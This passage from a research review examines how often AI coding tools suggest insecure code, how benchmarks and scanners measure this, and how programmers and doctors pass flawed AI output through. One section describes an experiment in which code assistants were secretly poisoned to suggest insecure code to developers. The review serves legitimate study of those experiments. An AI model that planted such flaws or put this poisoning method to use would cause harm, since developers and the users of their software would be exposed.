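Hard-coded credentials disappeared, as expected if the filter worked. SQL injection fell much less, and on one of its three prompts it rose from 12 of 25 suggestions to 19 of 27. Poorly protected passwords became rare, although GitHub had not named them as a target of the filter. Unsafe loading of data became about twice as common.

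Changes in measurement may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Majdinasab and colleagues used a newer version of CodeQL, which no longer ran some of the original custom checks, and they give the version change as one reason for the result on credentials. For passwords, Pearce and colleagues counted a weak hashing algorithm (the method that scrambles a password before storage) as the flaw. Majdinasab and colleagues write that they did not consider the algorithm's strength, though they also report that the top suggestions used more secure hashing. They also removed duplicates more strictly than Pearce and colleagues did.

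Two weaknesses, involving credentials and passwords, account for nearly all of the fall. Without them, 35% of the Python suggestions are vulnerable in the first study and 34% in the second. The filter may well have worked against hard-coded credentials, but the replication is weak evidence that Copilot became safer in general. To isolate the filter's effect, researchers would need to run the same model with the filter on and off.

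### Comparing Copilot with the people who made the mistake

A 40% rate of vulnerable suggestions may be higher or lower than the rate in code that programmers write themselves. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) compared Copilot with human programmers using 153 known vulnerabilities from the history of open-source C and C++ projects. For each one, they took the version of the file that contained it, deleted the faulty lines and everything after them, and asked Copilot to continue from that point. They kept its first suggestion.

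Of 153 suggestions, Copilot reproduced the original vulnerability in 51 (33.3%) and the developers' later fix in 39 (25.5%). The other 63 matched neither, and nobody established whether they were secure. Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, because it avoided many mistakes that people had made.

However, the comparison favours Copilot because the sample includes only places where a person had already written a flaw, which makes the human failure rate 100% by construction. Other programmers given the same unfinished files would probably have avoided many of the flaws too. The sample also excludes places where people wrote sound code and Copilot might have added a flaw. Copilot's own rate is uncertain because some suggestions were unclassified, and it would be 75% if all of those contained the original flaw.

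Copilot's training data may also have included the fixes, since the projects were public. It reproduced the fix for 41% of the vulnerabilities published in 2019 but only 16% of those from 2017. Asare and colleagues found no definitive evidence of memorisation. Their study is most useful as a test on code from real projects rather than scenarios written to provoke a flaw. Trials with programmers are needed to show whether they do better with the tool or without it.

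### How researchers detect a flaw, and how each method errs

The most common method is static analysis, in which a scanner examines code without running it. For example, CodeQL can report that a visitor's input reaches a database query without safeguards. A scanner can check thousands of programs, but it misses flaws that match none of its rules. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from the team that built SecurityEval, an early set of security tasks. In code that Copilot had written for those tasks, CodeQL found the weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. If the inspectors were right and CodeQL raised no false alarms, CodeQL caught a quarter of the flawed samples.

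Scanners also flag sound code. Pearce and colleagues checked samples of their results by hand but allow that CodeQL may have marked some safe programs as vulnerable. Both errors enter the measured rate:

measured rate = true rate × share of flaws caught + (1 − true rate) × share of sound programs flagged

Flaws that a scanner misses can distort comparisons between models as well as the overall measured rate. Suppose two models both write flawed code 40% of the time, and the scanner never raises a false alarm. It catches 80% of the first model's flaws but only half of the second's, because its rules fit the second model's coding style less well. The measured rates are then 32% and 20%, which makes the second model look much safer than it is.

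Manual review can answer questions that a scanner cannot, such as which kinds of uploaded file are dangerous for a particular website. But it is slow, and reviewers sometimes disagree. In the Copilot replication, two experienced reviewers cross-checked 20 suggestions and agreed on 18. Reviewers also tend to look only for the weakness under study, so a program they pass may still have a different one.

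The third method is to run the program and attack it. *MACGen* (2026), a paper on secure code generation, describes how two widely used benchmarks do this. In CWEval, each task has tests that try to trigger a specific weakness. In BaxBench, the model writes a complete server application, and testers attack it with exploits that experts have prepared. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw because the program has misbehaved, but a failed attack shows much less, since a query that is safe against one malicious input may be vulnerable to another. These tests therefore tend to miss real flaws more often than they report false ones.

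Such benchmarks are fairly small because somebody has to write the attacks. Some flaws also have no clear-cut test. The *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 98 tasks based on the Chinese company Alibaba's own software, with attacks that security experts wrote and reviewed. A language model judges the tasks that no test can decide. This brings back the problem Iyengar found, that AI judges often accept the same wrong answers.

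All three methods can rate code as secure when it does nothing. An empty function has no SQL injection vulnerability, so the early Copilot studies would have counted it as safe if it compiled. In the replication, most suggestions for one of the password scenarios contained errors, and the reviewers marked them as not vulnerable. Newer benchmarks therefore count a program as a success only if it both works and is secure.

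### Results for current models

Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval to test 32 models released between February 2024 and August 2026. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 tasks, for 380,800 programs in all. The prompts did not mention security. The researchers report two measures:

functionality-security gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

conditional vulnerability rate = insecure working programs / all working programs

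Among each company's newest large models, the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that both worked and were secure ran from 13 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 94% of the Gemini programs worked and roughly 66% both worked and were secure, so about 30% of the working programs were insecure. That last percentage better describes the situation of a programmer who tests her code and throws away whatever fails, because she is choosing among working programs.

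In all seven model families, the newest large model wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first one tested. The gap between functionality and security shrank only where security improved faster. Google's models improved a lot on both, but at one attempt per task their gap was not significantly smaller than in 2024.

Other tests of recent models give much lower scores. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study of four models and 200 tasks, funded by the security company Checkmarx. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task tested for. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the four, therefore scored at most 36% on these tasks, compared with about 66% on another set.

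Task selection can push the figure lower still. *RealSec-bench* (2026) uses tasks from real software projects, and none of the models it tested wrote correct and secure code on the first try more than 6% of the time. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts the tasks to the models under test, so that the models can usually write working code but rarely secure code. Only 5% to 10% of the programs from two small models were free of scanner warnings. Such a low score is useful for testing whether a new training method helps, since it leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it would be a badly misleading estimate of how those models usually perform.

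*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, lists security benchmarks with 98 to about 5,900 tasks and warns against comparing their figures directly.

The best-known figures in the industry come from Veracode, a company that sells security scanners. In its first round, *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks, and they introduced a vulnerability 45% of the time, a pass rate of 55%. A year later, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gave an average pass rate of 56% for 11 new models. In the latest round, from October 29, 2026, Veracode (2026) reports an average of 62%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

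The improvement is less clear than the headline suggests. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) confirmed from the published numbers that the 18 models' scores average 62%. But the scores for the four types of weakness in the test average only about 50%, and Veracode does not explain the difference. The October round also tested a different set of models from the July round, so part of the rise may come from which models were included.

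The record score is also doubtful, because Veracode gives the previous best as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on its 80 tasks a year earlier. Compared with that score, the best result has risen by one point.

The breakdown by weakness is more useful to a programmer than the average. In October the models passed 87% of the tests on cryptography and 84% of those on SQL injection. They passed only 18% on cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser, and 13% on log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's records. Vonk points out that a model can avoid cross-site scripting by using a standard safe function, whereas avoiding log injection requires following the user's input through the whole program.

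Santos de Moura and colleagues also found that log injection remained in nearly all working solutions, across every model family. Two tests with different tasks produced this result, so it is fairly solid. Their results differ on cross-site scripting, which OpenAI's newest large model avoided completely in CWEval. Veracode's 18% is an average over 18 models, which could include a few that do well, but the choice of tasks probably matters as well.

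### Comparing models and catching regressions

A fixed set of tasks is well suited to comparing models, or successive versions of one model, because each is tested in the same situations. It can reveal setbacks that an average hides. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never produced an integer overflow (a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it) in CWEval's tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the newest models. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest small model in the study, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses the researchers examined most closely.

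Some setbacks occur because a newer model writes more sophisticated code. In one task, the program has to search a text for whatever the user enters. Older models wrote a plain text search. The newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's entry as a pattern with special symbols, and an attacker can write a pattern that keeps the program busy for a very long time. A company that switches its coding tool to a newer model could introduce this flaw even if the upgrade improves security overall. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore advise developers to repeat their security checks after every change of model.

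The tests can also show what a team could do without waiting for a better model, such as adopting a safer library. When programs had to check a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure but only 4% of the Python ones. The Python library requires the programmer to specify the method for checking a signature, which prevents the usual mistake.

### Why 40% is not a rate for everyday use

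Pearce and colleagues describe their scenarios as artificial, because each one targets a particular weakness. Most everyday code offers no opening for SQL injection: it adds up a column or changes the colour of a button. The share of flawed suggestions in ordinary work depends on how often the risky situations arise:

everyday rate = share of suggestions made in risky situations × failure rate in those situations

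If 5% of a programmer's suggestions fall where such a flaw is possible, and 40% of those are flawed, then 2% of all her suggestions are flawed. If she writes login pages all day, the rate could be close to 40%. None of these benchmarks measures how often suggestions fall where a flaw is possible. They also don't usually count every weakness a program might have, so the true rate could be higher than this calculation gives.

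Suggestions for the same scenario resemble each other, so 1,689 programs from 89 scenarios provide much less information than programs from 1,689 separate scenarios would. Even if the 89 scenarios had been a random sample of programming work, the share with a vulnerable top suggestion (35 of 89) would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

No one accepted or rejected suggestions in these tests either, so finding out what share of accepted suggestions are flawed requires an experiment with people. With 40% of all suggestions flawed, 25% of accepted ones would be flawed if programmers accepted flawed suggestions half as often as sound ones, and 57% if they accepted them twice as often.

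## Trials comparing programmers with and without suggestions

Researchers can measure the finished-work failure rate by comparing programmers who have an AI tool with an unassisted control group. The results of three such trials, which used models from 2021 to 2023, appear to conflict. Researchers concluded from one trial that assisted programmers wrote less secure code. The results of another ruled out a large increase in severe flaws, and those of the third showed a possible benefit on a harder problem.

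### Five short tasks with an assistant in a separate window

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, studied 47 people, mostly university students. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the web. The assistant had its own window, where participants typed a request, read the answer and copied whatever they wanted into their program.

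Participants had up to two hours to complete six short tasks. The researchers later dropped one task because its wording was too vague. Two raters graded the answers to the other five. The table shows how many people in each group wrote an answer with no security mistakes, and how many wrote one the raters classed as insecure. The remaining answers were partly secure or impossible to judge.

| Task | Fully secure, with assistant | Fully secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
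|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

The gap was widest on encryption, where some assisted participants handed in simple ciphers that swap one letter for another. On the folder task, the assistant's code often checked that a file's path began with "/safedir" but not where the path led. A path such as "/safedir/../secrets" passes that check and opens a file outside the folder. On the signing task, the usual mistake was using a poor source of random numbers, which the raters counted as only partly insecure.

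Programmers doing the database task can easily introduce the same SQL injection flaw found in the shop's search page. Perry and colleagues report that 36% of assisted participants wrote vulnerable code, compared with 7% of the control group (p = 0.041). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. But in their breakdown of the grades, 21% of the control group is in the insecure category, which they define for this task as vulnerable to SQL injection. The control group had 14 people, so 7% is one person and 21% is three. With three, the same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the result depends on how two people's answers are counted.

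Some participants had far more experience than others, so chance differences between the groups could also have affected the results. Perry and colleagues adjusted for years of programming, student status and whether the person had taken a security class. They used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. With all five tasks pooled, the coefficient for having the assistant was −0.63, so the odds of a secure answer with the assistant were e^(−0.63), or 0.53, times the odds without it. The p-value was 0.056, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.28 to 1.02, so the data are consistent with anything from a large harm to no effect.

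Testing five tasks separately makes it more likely that at least one result will appear significant by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction allows for this by ranking the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The smallest p-value was 0.018, for encryption, and none of the five met its threshold, so the assistant had no statistically significant effect on any single task after the correction. The paper also gives p-values between 0.017 and 0.041 for particular kinds of mistake, but mentions no correction for those tests.

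The abstract's phrase "significantly less secure code" is thus stronger than the pooled result supports. The trial is still some evidence of harm, because assisted participants did worse on four of the five tasks and much worse on one. But the control group had only 14 people, so one person's result changes its percentages by about seven points.

### Confidence in insecure code

After each task, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. On every task, the assisted group's average rating was higher. Among people whose encryption code the raters judged insecure, the average was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. The 2.0 comes from only two people, so it is weak evidence about unassisted programmers.

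People who trusted the assistant more also tended to write less secure code with it. On the folder task, participants with secure answers rated their trust at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers. One participant, unsure about a requirement for an encryption key, decided to "trust my AI for now" and test later.

Perry and colleagues watched screen recordings to trace where mistakes came from. Twelve assisted participants wrote code open to SQL injection, and the assistant's output contributed to ten of those cases. They also compared each final answer with the assistant's closest output and found that 87% of secure answers differed from it substantially. People who know more about security are probably both more likely to edit and more likely to get the answer right, so this does not prove that editing makes code safer. On the database task, participants without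 security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 7% for those with experience.

### A shopping list in C

Sandoval and colleagues tested suggestions shown as grey text at the cursor. Their 58 participants, nearly all students, had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, such as ones to add an item or save the list to a file. Half of them received completions of up to about 250 characters from a less powerful Codex model whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second.

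C leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, so dangerous mistakes are easy to make. One student's function for printing an item was identical to a completion the tool had produced. It copied the item's name into a limited space without checking the length, so a long enough name would overwrite neighbouring memory. The function still passed the basic tests. Three of the researchers looked for such flaws by reading every program together, without knowing which group it came from. This took 66 person-hours.

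An ordinary statistical test asks whether two groups differ. If it finds no significant difference, the groups may be alike, or the trial may simply have been too small. Sandoval and colleagues wanted to show that the tool did not make code much worse, so they borrowed a non-inferiority test from medicine, where researchers use it to show that a treatment's side effects stay within an acceptable limit. The test starts from the assumption that the treatment is worse by more than a chosen margin, and the data have to rule that out. With a margin of 10%, the two hypotheses are:

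- Null hypothesis: mean flaw rate with the tool > 1.10 × mean flaw rate without it
- Alternative hypothesis: mean flaw rate with the tool < 1.10 × mean flaw rate without it

Suppose the control group writes 50 severe flaws per 1,000 lines, so the limit is 55. If the assisted group writes 45, with a plausible range of 36 to 54, the trial has shown non-inferiority, because the whole range is below 55. It has not shown that the tool helps, because the range includes 50. If the range were 30 to 60, the trial would have shown neither. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

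In the trial, the assisted group had fewer severe flaws per line on average than the control group, counting a flaw as severe if it is on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. For functions that compiled, the non-inferiority test gave p = 0.04, so the assisted group's rate was probably no more than 10% above the control group's. Functions that also passed the basic tests are the ones people would be most likely to ship. For these, the assisted group's average was 22% lower, but p was 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, because there were fewer functions to compare.

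The 10% margin is a limit on additional security bugs that the researchers chose before the trial. They acknowledge that the choice is subjective, and a team writing payment software might want a tighter limit. Readers sometimes mistake the margin for a finding. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), for example, describes the trial as showing that suggestions cause "only 10% more security bugs", but the group with suggestions averaged fewer than the control group.

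The comparison also depends on whether flaws are counted per line, per function or per person, because people with the tool wrote more lines and got more functions to compile.

| Severe flaws in functions that compiled | Without the tool | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 139 | 204 | +47% |
| Severe flaws in those functions | 290 | 451 | +56% |
| Severe flaws per function | 2.09 | 2.21 | +6% |
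| Severe flaws per participant | 10.0 | 15.6 | +56% |

The rate of flaws per line or per function is more useful to a company that would have written the remaining functions anyway, because the flaws would have come with those functions eventually. If the tool leads people to build software they would not otherwise have finished, the increase in flaws per participant is closer to what users of that software face.

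### Where the flaws came from

Sandoval and colleagues traced the origin of 564 flaws in the assisted group's code by comparing the code with the suggestions each person had accepted. People had written 60% of the code themselves, and it contained 63% of the flaws. Accepted suggestions, edited or not, made up 34% of the code and contained 36% of the flaws, so they were about as flawed per line as the code people typed. The matching was approximate, since a passage counted as the tool's even when up to about half of it had changed.

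The researchers also had the models write the program with no person involved. For each function, they kept the first version that compiled and gave up after ten attempts. They inspected only five of the resulting 30 programs for security, all from the model the students had used. Those five had 2.02 severe flaws per compiled function, compared with 2.21 for the students who used the tool. This comparison gives no evidence that the students filtered out severe flaws, though five programs are too few to settle the question.

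The paper examines one bug in more detail. When the shopping-list program adds an item, it receives the address in memory where the item's name is stored. The safe approach is to copy the name. If the program keeps only the address and another part of the program later frees that memory, the list may refer to something else. This "use after free" bug was more common in the assisted group than in the control group.

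Sandoval and colleagues list 24 assisted participants whose final file contained the bug, with the number of times each one saw it in a suggestion, accepted it and had it in the final file. They do not report totals, but the counts add up to 230 suggestions containing the bug, 53 acceptances (23%) and 53 instances in the final files.

The two counts of 53 match by coincidence. Eight of the instances in the final files belong to four people who never accepted a suggestion with the bug, and some of the accepted instances were gone by the end. One participant accepted the bug ten times and had five instances left. Another saw it 69 times and accepted it five times, which considerably lowers the overall acceptance rate from the 30% it would be without that person.

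Of the 22 people who saw the bug in a suggestion, 20 (91%) accepted it at least once, although people accepted it 23% of the times it was shown. That is roughly what one would expect when each person sees the same flaw about ten times. But the table lists only participants whose final file had the bug, so it omits anyone who saw it and always rejected it. The assisted group had 29 members, which leaves at most five such people. Even if all five saw the bug and rejected it every time, 20 of 27 people (74%) would have accepted it at least once.

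The bug first appeared in a suggestion for 17 of the 24 participants and in the participant's own file for the other seven. The tool then suggested it to five of those seven, so it can repeat a person's own mistake back to them.

### An easier and a harder problem

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024) gave 25 people, most of them graduate students, two problems in C. Each person solved one with Copilot and one without, and had an hour for each. One problem was to sign a user in to an application, and the other, which proved harder, was to carry out a series of transactions from a file. The researchers told participants to write secure code.

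Two reviewers checked each solution for 11 or 12 possible weaknesses, depending on the problem. The security score was the percentage of these that the solution avoided. Only solutions that passed a basic test counted.

On the sign-in problem, the median score was 81.8 both with and without Copilot. On the transactions problem, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without, a difference of one and a half weaknesses out of 12. Judging by the published averages and totals, the transactions comparison included ten solutions with Copilot and eight without. Neither problem's comparison was close to statistically significant (p = 0.44 and p = 0.36). Of the 17 people with valid solutions to both problems, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine without.

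Asare and colleagues suggest that people stop worrying about security when they struggle to make a program work at all, while the security of Copilot's suggestions doesn't fall in the same way. Participants edited 17% of the suggestions they accepted on the harder problem and 22% on the easier one, which fits that explanation. The explanation is plausible, but the trial is weak evidence for it because the two problems also differed in other ways and most participants had never used Copilot before.

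### Why the three trials differ

The three trials' results differ less than their conclusions do. The interval from Perry and colleagues just includes no effect, and Asare and colleagues had too few solutions to exclude either a benefit or a harm. A trial would normally need about 190 people in each group to detect a fall in secure answers from 50% to 36%, the size of the gap on the database task, but each of the three had fewer than 60 people in total.

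Some of the difference may still be real, and the interface is one likely reason. Someone who copies a whole answer also takes its approach, such as which cipher or library to use. On the signing task, the weak random numbers came directly from the library, and the assistant often used libraries labelled insecure in their own documentation. In the shopping-list trial, the researchers had already designed the data structure and specified the functions, so a short completion determined less of the program's design. However, shorter suggestions don't guarantee more scrutiny. Participants in the trial by Asare and colleagues accepted about 84% of Copilot's suggestions.

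The programming language matters too. Two of the trials used only C, and the single C task in the trial by Perry and colleagues was the only one on which the assisted group did not do worse. But participants never copied an answer directly on that task, partly because the assistant kept producing JavaScript or Go when they wanted C. The assistant therefore had little chance to do harm, and the result adds little support to the other two trials. C also gives people many chances to introduce flaws themselves. In the shopping-list trial, the most common flaw was failing to check for a null pointer, which both groups did often.

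The trials also measured different things. Perry and colleagues graded each answer as a whole, including many that didn't work, so one serious mistake could make an answer insecure. Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line, so if two programs had the same number of flaws, the longer one looked safer. Asare and colleagues used a score that gives every weakness the same weight, so leaking a little memory counts as much as letting an attacker into the database.

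The trials also differed in time pressure. Programmers given two hours for six tasks had little time to test and rewrite their code, unlike those given two weeks. No trial has varied these conditions one at a time with the same model and tasks, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Trials published in 2026

More recent trials have used newer models, though still older ones than programmers use in late 2026. They also included chat, so they do not isolate the effect of inline suggestions. The largest is *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the work of 159 developers from a freelancing platform, split equally between no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini and the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to write part of a website in Python where users register, log in and manage a list of links, and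 to pay attention to security.

The study measured the share of the 138 working solutions that had each of five flaws. One flaw was vulnerability to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user never intended.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
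| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

On average, people avoided 1.81 of the five flaws without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = 0.077). A simple test on the underlying counts, with both Gemini groups combined, gives a p-value below 0.01 for password storage and about 0.1 for SQL injection. The SQL injection result is in the opposite direction from the one Perry and colleagues reported, but neither result is conclusive.

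Programming experience had a clearer effect. With the other factors held constant, one standard deviation more experience (roughly five years) raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23% (p = 0.011). Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't fully replace experience. The overall trend is in Gemini's favour, however, and their data do not show that it is useless for security.

The trial's design also has a weakness. The researchers excluded 30 people who said afterwards that they had not followed the rules about which AI tool to use, seven from the group without AI and 23 from the Gemini groups. The remaining groups may therefore differ in ways that random assignment would otherwise have evened out. Because the work was remote, the researchers could not check whether the other participants had followed the rules.

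Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers write two pieces of Java code, one with Copilot running OpenAI's GPT-4o and one without. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone completed it, taking 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. The other, harder task was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers wrote working code for this task, compared with 10 of 22 without.

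No solution to either task was fully secure, so the share of fully secure solutions can't show any difference between the groups. The counts of individual flaws barely differed either. On the connection task, nobody checked that the certificate matched the server's name, which lets an attacker with a certificate for another site impersonate the server. Eighteen of 22 people with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it allowed outdated versions of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version. But Copilot doubled the number of working programs on the Gmail task, and so doubled the number of working programs that were insecure.

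Most participants believed that their code was secure, with or without Copilot. On the Gmail task, two people with Copilot and five without it recognised that their code was insecure. On the connection task, one person with Copilot and three without it did. These differences were not significant, and on the connection task a smaller share of people agreed that their code was secure with Copilot (63%) than without it (77%). The trial therefore doesn't confirm Perry and colleagues' finding that assisted participants were more confident, though false confidence was common in both groups.

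Only two participants deliberately mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, although everyone knew that the researchers would assess the security of their code. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code to follow good security practice. It corrected 13 of 14 problems with the protocol version but only 42% of the missing name checks. On the Gmail task, it completely missed several flaws. Asking for a security review can therefore remove some flaws that people leave in, at least on simpler tasks.

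*The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering* (Aribe and Labastida, 2026) describes a smaller trial that compared 30 people's work under three conditions. It reports that scanners found 10% more vulnerabilities with Copilot than without AI, and 22% more when people programmed entirely by chat. The paper does not give the number of vulnerabilities and describes the baseline as "minimal", so a 10% increase could mean very few additional vulnerabilities.

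Most of these trials also measure security only in working code, which can bias the comparison. If a tool helps weaker programmers finish, their code is counted in the assisted group, while similar programmers in the control group are excluded because their programs don't run. The tool then looks less safe than it is. In the trial by Jost and colleagues, the bias could instead make free Gemini look safer than it is, since only 41 of 53 people who used it wrote working code, compared with 47 of 53 without AI. Publishing security results for everyone who took part, with unfinished work as a separate category, would let readers see how much this matters.

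## Experiments that plant faults in suggestions and count what gets through

In the trials with programmers, researchers counted the flaws in finished code but couldn't control which flawed suggestions each participant saw. In experiments with planted faults, researchers choose the flawed suggestions, so they can measure the pass-through rate directly.

That rate is hard to measure in ordinary use, because someone would have to find all the flaws that users overlooked. In the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, for example, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (details the model had made up) in 6.5% of an AI system's responses, and doctors overseeing the system identified most hallucinations. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any invented details that sounded right to them.

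### Eighteen messages from patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

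PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes an experiment in which 20 doctors were given AI drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. Between 35% and 45% of them sent each faulty draft unedited. At least a fifth therefore changed something in each faulty draft but left the error in, so an edit does not necessarily mean that the doctor checked the draft.

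The doctors' review made a modest difference. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. If doctors sent two thirds of those uncorrected and added no errors of their own, the average doctor would still send about 2.7 faulty replies (15%).

Afterwards, 15 of the 20 doctors (75%) agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 18 (90%) agreed that they were trustworthy. Nineteen of the 20 had sent at least one faulty reply, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent one.

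All the doctors in this experiment had AI drafts, so it can't show whether they would have done better without them. A doctor writing her own reply is unlikely to recommend a stomach remedy if she recognises ketoacidosis, but she might miss it.

### Insecure code, with and without a tool

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did include a control group. Thirty professional developers did three short Python tasks: encrypting social security numbers, looking up students in a database, and running a system command to find a website's IP address. Ten developers had a tool that wrote whole answers from a description, ten had one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers had set up both tools to suggest insecure code for these tasks and didn't tell the participants.

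The table shows the share of developers whose finished code had each flaw. The figures in brackets are the share whose flaw came from the tool's suggestion.

| Flaw | Whole answers | Short completions | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

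Each group of ten had 40 opportunities to take a flaw from the tool. Developers given whole answers took the flaw 33 times, and those given short completions took it 13 times. Many in the short-completion group began by searching the web and pasted in a complete example. This left the tool nothing to complete, so they never saw the insecure suggestion. Their lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people judge short completions more carefully.

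The SQL results show why a control group matters. Nine of the ten developers given whole answers took the injectable query from the tool, but nine of the ten without a tool wrote one themselves. The tool was the direct source of the flaw in the first group, but there is no sign that it increased the number of vulnerable programs.

On encryption, the developers without a tool did much better. With about ten people per group, a simple test comparing them with the whole-answer group gives p-values of about 0.01 for the key and 0.005 for the mode, and 0.07 for command injection. But four of the developers without a tool had found the same web page, which contained a secure example. The comparison is partly between a bad suggestion and a good web page, and different search results might have changed the outcome.

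Twelve of the 30 developers worked in cybersecurity, and eight of those had a tool. None of the eight used a secure key. One tried to generate a random key, hit errors, ran short of time, and settled for the fixed key the tool had suggested. Another had chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted the weak one while fixing an unrelated error.

### Mammograms with a wrong label

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave more protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images on a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

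When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they got more than half of these images wrong.

According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, the figures of about 80% are for images with correct suggestions. If correct suggestions helped the radiologists, their accuracy without suggestions would have been below 80%, and wrong suggestions would have done less harm than the drop implies. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

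The source of the advice may matter less than whether it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers another experiment, in which physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels.

Researchers can also study omission errors, in which a person misses something that the tool failed to flag. In a small eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them.

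### Where checking fails

Most planted-fault experiments report how many faults people missed but not why. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also traced how people came to miss them. In the study, 36 programmers completed six Python tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the supplied automatic tests. Participants left 43 of the 71 defects (61%) in the code they handed over, and in 79% of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

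In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this. A programmer could find the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but often they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In 34 of the 43 misses, they never produced evidence of the defect. In five more, they produced evidence but didn't recognise what it meant, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

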